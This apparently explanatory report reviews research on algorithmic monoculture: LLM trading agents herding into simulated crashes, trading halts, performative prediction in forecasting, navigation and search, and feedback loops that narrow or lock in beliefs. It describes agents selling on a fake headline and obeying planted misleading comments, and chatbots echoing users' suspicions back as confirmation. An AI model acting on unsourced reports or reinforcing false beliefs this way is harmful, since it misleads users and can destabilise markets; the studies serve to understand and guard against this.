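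Firms may also adapt. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) compares firms that all interview the algorithm's top-scoring applicants with firms that take their rivals' behaviour into account. When every firm interviews the top scorers, each applicant gets the same decision everywhere, and the firms compete for the same few people. A firm that expects this competition may do better to interview a lower-scoring applicant whom the others have overlooked. Baek and colleagues show that such strategic choices can greatly improve overall welfare.

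To adapt in this way, a firm has to know or guess that its rivals use the same ranking. Even then, firms that look further down the list will find good applicants whom the model ranked slightly too low, but are unlikely to reach someone it wrongly placed near the bottom. She could try rewriting her CV, but firms rarely tell rejected applicants what lowered their ranking. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to selection, which would occasionally give her a chance.

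## Herding in financial markets

Good financial advice can become harmful when many investors receive it at once. An investor who sells after bad news usually limits her loss, but thousands who sell within minutes can push the price far below what the shares are worth. This is called herding, which means that many market participants trade in the same direction at the same time. In some simulations, language models trade so similarly that they cause a crash, while in others they herd less than people do. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, and in 2026 regulators were still treating the danger as one to prepare for.

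### How many small sales become a crash

When an investor sells shares, the buyers who offer the highest price take the first few, and the rest go to buyers who offer less. Traders call this drop in price "price impact". It is greatest in a thin market, where few buyers are waiting.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a market simple enough to show the arithmetic. A share is worth $100, and each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so selling 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. Value traders, who buy when the price is below $100, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of the gap. If everyone else sells s shares a second, the price stops falling when buying matches selling:

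Fall in dollars = s / 80

If a fund sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, it sells 200 a second, and the formula gives a price fall of $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. If 400 investors each hold 300 of those shares instead, and the same news prompts them all to sell within four minutes, they sell 500 shares a second, and the formula gives a fall of $6.25 for the same number of shares.

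When nearly all of 400 simulated investors sold this way, the price actually fell by more than 9%. The formula doesn't account for buyers becoming scarcer as prices swing. Wang and Saxena let each sale's impact grow up to fivefold with recent volatility because something similar happened in the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour.

Forced selling can push a falling price down further, which forces more selling. An investor who bought with borrowed money may have to sell when the price drops, and a stop-loss order sells automatically at a preset price. In the simulation, stop-loss orders set at a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half. The first sales triggered other investors' orders, which triggered still more.

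Herding can harm investors even when none of them gets bad advice. Wang and Saxena also simulated true news that cut the value of the shares by 8%. A single investor who sells promptly on such news does well. But when 400 AI trading agents reacted to it, they pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. A reviewer could approve each sale, yet the agents' investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares.

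### Do different models make the same trades?

Jillian Ross and colleagues tested whether language models trade alike even after allowing for their shared view of the right price. For *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, they gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, trends, levels of volatility and analysts' opinions. They then split each trade into two parts:

Trade = λ × (value − price) + remainder

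The first part pushes the price towards the value, and λ measures how strongly. The remainder is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. Remainders mostly cancel out across a crowd of traders unless they are correlated. Their variance was 0.021 for a single model, and the researchers estimated that averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so the average remainder of a huge crowd of these traders would vary about as much as the average of two independent ones. The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general benchmarks.

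The link with capability is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.001 suggests. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs and the pairs are not independent. The paper's appendix lists eight models, including the small Llama-3.2-3B, which scored far below the others on one of the two capability measures. If it was among the seven, its six pairs could account for much of the trend. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model.

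Ross and colleagues warn that buying models from several companies may not help, because pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies. But the eight listed models include two from each of four companies, so at most three of the 21 pairs could share a company, which is too few to rule out an effect.

A correlated remainder is not necessarily a mistake, because all the models saw the same trends and analysts' opinions, and a sensible trader may respond to both. The study has no baseline from human traders given the same 64 scenarios. A higher correlation alone does not make a crowd riskier, since a more capable model may also have smaller remainders.

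### Sound and misleading information

The same study simulated markets in which copies of a single language model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the average distance between price and true value, called tracking error, fell steadily for all three models tested. When agents share accurate information, acting alike moves the price to the right level faster.

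In a further test, every agent's prompt also included eight comments in every round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the agents still traded towards the true value every time, so a shared news feed did no damage by itself. When all eight comments said that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and only language models were trading, tracking error reached five to seven times its level in a market of random traders.

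This shows that misinformation can turn a stabilizing crowd into a destabilizing one, but the test was severe. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. If the true value is 120, an agent that obeys will aim for a price of about 92 to 96, and it would make this mistake even if no other agent did. The experiment therefore measures obedience to a false instruction as much as any tendency to herd. It also used only three runs per condition, and each market contained copies of one model, so it could not show whether a mixture of models would do better.

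### Leaving a fund before the others

In the European Central Bank bulletin *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors who must choose whether to redeem their shares in a fund, which means taking their money out. If too many redeem, the fund fails and those who stayed get nothing.

Suppose redeeming pays €1 and staying pays €1.20 if the fund survives. A very strong fund survives even if everyone redeems, so staying is best. A very weak fund fails whatever investors do, so redeeming is best. A fund between these extremes survives only if enough investors stay, so each investor should do what they expect the others to do. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it.

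The researchers compared language models with Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate Q of what each action pays and updates it after each attempt:

New Q = old Q + α × (payoff − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest result changes the program's estimate. Suppose staying pays €1.20 in 19 rounds out of 20 and nothing in the remaining one, for an average of €1.14. With α = 0.5, one bad round cuts the estimate for staying from €1.20 to €0.60. Redeeming now looks better, and while the program keeps redeeming, it gets no new evidence that staying usually pays more. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too.

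In the simulations, all the Q-learning investors redeemed even when the fund was strong, because they had independently learned the same excessive caution. The language models never redeemed from a strong fund. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, however, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed.

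The language models acted more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's health. An investor with a favourable estimate has reason to think that others have favourable estimates too, which gives it a basis for a choice that would otherwise be arbitrary. Giving agents different information will therefore not always make them behave differently.

These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Their agents saw an estimate of the share's value, which pointed to a correct trade, and later received commentary that pushed them all the same way. By contrast, the prompt in the middle range of the redemption game gives no reason to prefer either action. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in their 64 scenarios before comparing models, which removes much of the kind of random disagreement that Anand and colleagues observed.

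It is harder to say whether trading algorithms or language models matter more. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, while language models mainly advise small investors. But a basic Q-learning program is a crude stand-in for a trading firm's software, which normally has risk limits and human supervision.

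### Copying others and inflating bubbles

Investors can also herd by imitating each other. In an information cascade, a trader ignores her own information because she assumes that earlier buyers or sellers knew more.

In a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models instead of the original financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

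When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximize profit, as a financial firm might, the models began to follow the crowd when that was profitable, though they still passed up most such chances. They also followed it more often when it was unprofitable. Default models may therefore be a poor guide to how the versions that firms use will behave. Models that resist imitating each other can also still sell at the same time if their own information comes from the same source, such as a single headline.

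Older models also produced smaller bubbles than people did. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory market in which a share is always worth 14 units, because it pays an average dividend of 0.7 a round and cash earns 5% interest (0.7/0.05 = 14). In 19 human markets, the average price was typically about 21 units away from this value. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the typical gap was about 0.7, and for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, it was about 5.

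The models that priced most accurately also tended to use less varied strategies. This similarity does little harm when an asset's value is easy to calculate, as it is in these markets, but real investors have to estimate value from incomplete and sometimes false reports. Accurate traders also do not guarantee an accurate price, since one of the three markets that mixed all six models had a noticeable bubble.

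### From one headline to a flash crash

Wang and Saxena linked models' trading decisions to market behavior. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash market snapshots in which the model held 300 shares. Half the snapshots included an unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts. When the report was included, Luna sold shares in 77% of cases and the other two models sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the entire holding.

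The researchers then simulated agents that made the same choices equally often, each deciding once every four minutes. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% of runs with 200, and in every run with 300.

Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the headline, because all three sell in response to it. Mixing helped more in a crash with another cause, because the models react differently to falling prices. DeepSeek often sells once it has lost money, Gemini sometimes buys, and Luna does nothing. A crash that was 9.2% without agents deepened to 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, but only to 12.8% with 400 agents of mixed types.

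Crashes depended heavily on timing. When the agents' decision cycles ranged from one to ten minutes, only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents crashed. The agents still agreed that they should sell, but the value traders had more time to buy.

So few agents are needed partly because the market is small. The 400 agents hold $12 million of shares in total, and Wang and Saxena compare the market's depth to that of a thinly traded stock. They report that the broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, but those accounts presumably hold many different stocks. A crash of this kind requires enough agents to hold the same stock and react to the same report within minutes.

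People also act on false news. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold when Wang and Saxena showed them a version of that release, but the study has no human comparison, so it cannot show that the models are more likely to act on false news than the traders they might replace.

Some models were more cautious about other hoaxes. Luna almost always held its shares after a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually on the grounds that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases after a famous false tweet that mentioned Barack Obama by name and reported an attack on the White House. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently memorized the hoax, so tests based on well-known hoaxes may make a model look more careful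 than it is.

### Why trading halts can miss the fall

Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a sharp price move. Under Limit Up-Limit Down, the American rule for large stocks, a stock's price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

In 300 simulated runs with 200 or 400 agents, the fake headline never triggered a trading pause. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. If a price drops steadily from $100 to $91.80 in that time, the average is about $96.70, and the price ends only about 5% below it.

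Wang and Saxena compared this pause with three controls on the agents themselves. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Large sale by a fund | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents ignore news without a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
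| Agents stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Agents' orders freeze after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze works best overall because it responds to the price within seconds, without waiting for a language model to reason about it. It also halts some harmless trading. Gemini agents, which trade more in quiet markets, triggered it 2.4 times an hour when nothing was wrong. Requiring a second source helps only against false news, and the second outlet may have copied the first.

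The loss limit works because it stops an agent from trading. A stop-loss order uses the same 3% threshold but sells the shares, and these sales caused the collapses described earlier. Automatic selling is far more dangerous than the loss limit when many investors use it, even though it may seem safer for a single investor.

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published academic designs for trading agents, and none describes a halt that works without waiting for the model. Commercial products may have such controls.

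### Evidence from real investors

*Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults said they had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. Of the AI users, 37% used it for investment research and recommendations. If both figures refer to the same users, about one adult in five has asked AI about investments. The survey doesn't show how many of them bought or sold anything as a result, or whether they received the same suggestions.

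Trading records would be better evidence. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) used account-level data to study how AI affects individual investors. But to identify herding, researchers need to know whether chatbot users buy and sell the same shares at the same time more often than similar investors who don't use chatbots. A change in how much or how well people trade would not show this by itself.

A standard measure of herding makes this comparison possible. For each share and week, let p be the proportion of a group's trades that are purchases, and let p̄ be the group's average proportion across all shares:

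Herding = |p − p̄| − the difference expected by chance

Suppose half of all trades are purchases, but 70 of 100 chatbot users who trade a particular stock buy it. The difference is 20 percentage points. Chance would typically produce about 4 of those, which leaves 16 as the measure of herding. If the same measure is 14 for other investors trading that stock that week, most of the herding among chatbot users has some other cause, such as company news. If the gap between the two groups widened when a popular chatbot changed its model, that would be stronger evidence of the chatbot's influence.

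Researchers have not traced any of the real crashes discussed here to shared advice from language models. Ross et al. and Wang and Saxena both use the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, which involved older trading algorithms. Smaller episodes could have escaped notice, because an exchange's records show which orders arrived but not whether a chatbot suggested them.

### What regulators did in 2026

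In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons). Systemic risk is a threat to the working of the whole financial system. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April 2026 and said the Bank was testing whether AI agents could amplify a sell-off by herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

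In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra in June, Breeden (2026) said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She also asked whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that such guardrails would need to react faster than the existing exchange pause.

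The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned that month that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure could lead institutions to act alike and worsen market stress. But the 12 recommended practices in its consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), are not binding and mainly concern how each institution manages its own AI. A bank could follow all of them and still sell the same bonds when its rivals do. The final report in October kept a similar focus on managing AI within each firm, judging by PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

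Other dangers received more attention. When FSB chair Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August, the FSB (2026) highlighted his warnings about cyberattacks and investors' growing use of borrowed money. Borrowing also matters for herding because it increases the forced selling that could follow a shared mistake.

In November, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that greater reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports his concern that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs. Bank customers, like the fund investors in the redemption game, have reason to withdraw their money if they expect others to.

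The main joint research effort is *Project Logos*, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will put language models in charge of simulated investment portfolios and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to find out what makes the models' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they will also study behaviour under stress and ways to change it. The rule-based managers will provide a baseline that Ross and colleagues' 64 scenarios lacked, but showing whether AI makes herding worse would also require a comparison with human managers.

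## Forecasts and advice that change what they predict

Suppose two roads lead into a city, and each takes 10 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. If drivers split evenly, both roads take 20 minutes. One morning the northern road has slightly fewer cars, so a navigation app recommends it to everyone. All the drivers follow the advice, so the northern road takes 30 minutes, while the empty southern road would take 10. If the app learns from that morning's traffic, it sends everyone to the southern road the next day, and that road takes 30 minutes.

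The northern road was faster until people acted on the advice to take it. Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Such a forecast can make itself wrong, as this one did, or help make itself come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. Share prices also respond to forecasts when traders act on them. Language models may create a slower feedback loop through their training data, since people write with a model's help and later models learn from what they wrote.

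### What navigation apps do to traffic

Route advice can help everyone if few enough drivers follow it. Suppose 70% of drivers take the northern road out of habit. An app then sends all its users south, while the other drivers keep to their habits.

| Share of drivers who use the app | Northern road | Southern road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 minutes | 16 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
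| 29% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 57% | 16 minutes | 24 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

An app with live data would stop recommending the southern road once it filled up, but queues could still form. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled roads with limited capacity, where app users respond to current conditions and other drivers have fixed preferences. Traffic in the model always settles into a steady pattern, but depending on how many drivers use the app, that pattern can let only part of the traffic through while a queue builds up at the start.

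Most of the evidence on real cities also comes from simulations. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) found that drivers in Salt Lake City who followed the app's routes saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter and there was less congestion for the app's advice to worsen. The simulation's developers expected larger savings in heavy traffic.

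Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* that heavy traffic can also reverse the benefit. They fed routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom into a traffic simulator for Florence, Milan and Rome, and raised the share of drivers who followed a service from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to imitate imperfect knowledge. When everyone followed the same service, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome.

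The effect on emissions differed between cities. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Rome, Bing Maps worked best when only 20% of drivers followed it, and wide adoption raised emissions by 9.1% compared with no app. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services in Milan sent drivers to main roads with spare capacity, whereas Rome's main roads were already crowded. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for each driver's fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the other services.

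The simulation probably exaggerates the crowding. The researchers requested routes for typical traffic conditions, so the services could not react to the jams their advice caused. The results also depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people would drive without an app.

Google Research tested a change to Google Maps on real traffic in ten large US cities over six months, alternating by day between the normal version and an altered one. The altered version guided trips away from selected congested stretches of road when a similar route took about as long. Because the whole city switched at once, the comparison can include effects on drivers who don't use the app, which an experiment on randomly chosen trips would miss. But both versions give advice, so the comparison can't show what traffic would be like without navigation apps.

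### When retraining catches up with its own effects

Developers usually respond to a changing world by retraining their models on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which retraining succeeds when the model itself causes the changes.

Write θ for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes once the model is in use, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one case z. The performative risk is the average error in the world that the model has helped to produce:

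PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice because they affect both the forecasts and the outcomes. A model is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model again. Each round of retraining chooses new settings to suit the world that the last ones produced:

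θₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity, the furthest that the distribution of outcomes can move when the settings change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance that the cases would have to move to turn one into the other.
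- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the error rises steeply on either side of the best settings, which holds the model in place.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change.

After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. The retrained forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, like the app that sends everyone north one day and south the next.

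The proof covers only loss functions with a suitable shape, so it excludes most modern neural networks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that later work extended the result to neural networks, and describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps.

### An accurate forecast of a doubled outcome

Suppose a shop sells 10 pallets of bottled water before a typical storm. It then starts to publish a sales forecast, and customers who expect high demand buy more:

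Average sales = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

A model trained on the old records forecasts 10 pallets, and the shop sells 15. After retraining, the model forecasts 15 and the shop sells 17.5. With further retraining, sales rise to 18.75, then 19.375, and approach 20, where the forecast matches sales because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With squared-error loss, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5, so each round halves the remaining distance to 20. If customers added 1.2 pallets for each pallet in the forecast, sales and forecasts would rise until the shop ran out of water.

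At 20 pallets, the forecast is accurate. An auditor who compares it with sales will find no error, although sales have doubled. If the random variation from storm to storm stays the same, the model is also performatively optimal, because no other forecast would have a smaller error. Performative risk measures only how well a model predicts the world it has helped to produce. It does not measure whether people were better off before.

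Someone has to vary the forecast to discover the effect. If half of a group of similar shops announce 20 pallets and the other half announce 16, the first half will sell an average of 20 and the second half 18. The four-pallet difference in the forecast changes sales by two pallets, which gives the 0.5 in the formula.

A company can also reduce its errors by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, but the same numbers could describe a video service. Suppose fans of a genre finish 60% of its videos and other viewers finish 40%. The service promotes videos according to its forecasts, which shifts each group's rate by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. The stable forecast for fans is 62.5%, which matches the share they then finish. But forecasting 66.7% for fans and 33.3% for the others gives a lower average squared error, even though fans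 then finish only 63.3%. The stronger promotion moves both groups' rates further from 50%, which makes individual viewers easier to predict.

### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish this kind of steering from ordinary learning, which takes people's behaviour as given. They define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

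P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average over people u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here z(u) describes what person u does now, z_f(u) describes what they would do if the firm took action f, and E is the average over chance. An investigator doesn't need to know why people respond or how the firm makes money. Testing any single action gives a lower bound on P, because P is the largest effect of any possible action.

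In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly that personalizes its decisions has the most performative power. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes can each have none, because users would switch. But low performative power for each firm doesn't rule out aggregate harm. If several chatbots share a slant, a company that changed its own answers might only lose users, and the shared slant would still affect everyone.

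In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power for online search. They asked 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, for instance by swapping the first two. The extension recorded which position volunteers clicked but not what they searched for. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

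Google's top-ranked result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place, a drop of 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when moved down two places. On pages with a shopping box, the combination of a lower position, adverts and the box reduced its clicks by 66%.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks. Judged by clicks alone, each of these orders would look largely correct, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them as close to performatively stable. Google's order was still informative, because its first choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first.

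The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the volunteers may not be typical. The extension also made only small changes, partly because users react to large ones. An experiment on Bing in the European Commission's case against Google had to stop after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The measured effects are therefore a lower bound on what a search engine could do.

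### What a test of a chatbot would need

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a similar extension that would alter chatbots' answers. It would be harder to design because a prose answer has no ranking to shuffle and often no link to click.

The experimenters would first need alternative answers of equal quality. If a user asks which laptop to buy, the extension could list the same three suitable models in a different order. If a user asks about policy, it could show one of two sound explanations that emphasize different causes. If one version were worse, the test would measure the effect of poor advice rather than the chatbot's ability to steer people between acceptable options.

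The researchers would also need to know what users did afterwards. A click on a search result happens at once, but someone may buy the laptop in a shop a week later, or vote a month later. The researchers would have to follow up with volunteers who had agreed to receive altered answers without knowing which answers were altered.

Search experiments can change the arrangement of results from one query to the next, on the assumption that one results page doesn't affect how people respond to another. That assumption would often fail for a chatbot, since it may remember earlier conversations and one answer may prompt the next question. Researchers should therefore assign each person to one version of the chatbot for the whole study. To detect crowding or feedback, they would have to assign whole towns or workplaces to the same version, because the advice one person receives can affect someone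 else's outcome.

Detecting small effects would require many people. A study needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 51% in a single yes/no choice. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could use just 85 volunteers because the effects were large and each person supplied over 500 clicks on average, far more than the number of times anyone votes or changes jobs.

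### A spiral through training data

Feedback through training data takes longer because a new model has to be trained. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who already know how to do a task, such as writing an abstract, and want the result to match their own taste. The AI has information about how tastes vary in the population but not about what any particular user wants. Users can make the effort to explain their wishes in detail or accept output closer to the default.

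People with common tastes accept the AI's default output, those with less common tastes explain more of what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. The finished work varies less than people's tastes do. If the next AI is trained on that work, its estimate of people's tastes will be too narrow, and users will have to explain more to get something unusual. Some will decide it isn't worth the effort, which narrows the next round of training data. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenization "death spiral".

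A simplified version shows when the spiral stops. Suppose tastes have a variance of 1, and each request conveys the user's taste with a random error of variance s. An AI that expects tastes to have variance V gives the request a weight of V/(V + s) and fills in the rest from its default. The variance of the finished work is

New V = (V/(V + s))² × (1 + s)

The next AI learns from this work, so the resulting variance becomes its V. With fairly precise requests (s = 0.25), the variance falls from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.73, and settles at about 0.65. With vaguer requests (s = 0.5), it falls to 0.67, then 0.49, and continues towards zero. The threshold between settling above zero and falling towards it is s = 1/3.

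In this version, everyone gives the same amount of detail however narrow the AI becomes. In the full model, people can react by explaining more or giving up on the AI, and both reactions slow the spiral. Variety can move in cycles, shrinking until enough users react, then recovering, then shrinking again. Making it easier for users to say what they want also helps, as reducing s does here.

Nobody has shown that such a spiral is under way. Wright and colleagues compared chatbots with Google search and found that newer models mostly gave more varied answers than older ones, which is the opposite of what a spiral would produce.

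### The lock-in hypothesis

In the model of Castro and colleagues, people's tastes stay the same and only their work changes. Qiu and colleagues consider a feedback loop that changes what people believe. A user tells a chatbot about a suspicion, and the developer trains a new version on such conversations. When the new version expresses the same suspicion, the user takes it as independent confirmation, although part of it came from her. She grows more confident and says so in her next conversation. Qiu and colleagues call the result lock-in, in which a population settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

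They represent this with one AI and N − 1 people who are all estimating some quantity. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The group converges on a false answer if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 exceed the threshold. Above it, the double-counted confidence grows faster than the evidence, even though everyone in the model keeps receiving new, unbiased evidence.

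Whether lock-in occurs depends heavily on λ₁. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI does the same and treats 100 people's beliefs as one average opinion, λ₁ is 1/100 and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

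In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized those opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence about human users.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. Their main measure was the variety of ideas in users' own messages, mostly those about morality, politics or religion. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

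They also used a method similar to Burtch's test of the random seed 42 to check whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new version of a model. The trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

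The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and even a real drop would not establish the loop. A new version may be better at certain jobs, so people ask it a narrower range of questions, whether or not the developer trained it on users' conversations. Narrower messages also don't show that users' beliefs are false or fixed. A developer could test the loop more directly by training two versions that differ only in whether their training data includes recent user data, then randomly assigning users to them.

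### One shared assistant or many personal ones

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, ask whether retraining makes writers' styles more alike than a fixed assistant would. Each author i has a preferred style rᵢ, a list of how often they like to use certain words and constructions. The weight λ measures how far an author conforms to the assistant's style q. Over time, the author's style approaches

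(1 − λ)rᵢ + λq

If two authors use the same assistant, the λq term is the same for both, so the difference between their styles shrinks to 1 − λ times the difference they would prefer. Retraining changes q, which shifts both styles in the same direction without changing the difference between them. A personalized assistant learns a share ρ from its own user and the rest from everyone. The table shows the results for λ = 0.8.

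| Assistant | Formula for the remaining difference | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 1 − λ | 20% |
| Shared, retrained on everyone's writing | 1 − λ | 20% |
| Personalized, half from its own user (ρ = 0.5) | (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) | 33% |
| Personalized, entirely from its own user (ρ = 1) | (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) | 100% |

In simulations with 100 authors, a score for stylistic variety rose from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ increased from 0 to 1. Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit any of these parameters to real writers, and the model covers style rather than ideas.

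In a further version, authors choose their degree of conformity, λ. Clear, standard prose benefits the writer, but a distinctive style also benefits others, because they stand out more when not everyone sounds alike. Authors ignore this benefit and so conform too much. If the reward for sounding standard is 3, and staying true to one's style and standing out are each worth 1, authors choose λ = 2/3, when 1/2 would be best for the group. If nobody cares about standing out, the convergence does no harm.

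Castro and colleagues predict a possible spiral and Thejaswi and colleagues do not, largely because the assistants in their models treat unusual users differently. In the spiral, a retrained assistant gives unusual requests less weight, so it becomes harder to steer. In Thejaswi and colleagues' style model, writers keep a fixed part of their preferred style however narrow the assistant becomes. Variety therefore survives if people keep their own preferences and can still get an assistant to follow them. Researchers could measure whether assistants remain steerable by giving successive versions of a model the same unusual requests and checking how closely each version follows them.

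Personalization preserves differences between people, but it doesn't make their beliefs more accurate. Qiu and colleagues point out that it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. With a single user, their condition becomes λ₁λ₂ > 1, so a person and an assistant that trust each other too much can still lock in a false belief.

### Whether fresh human data breaks the loop

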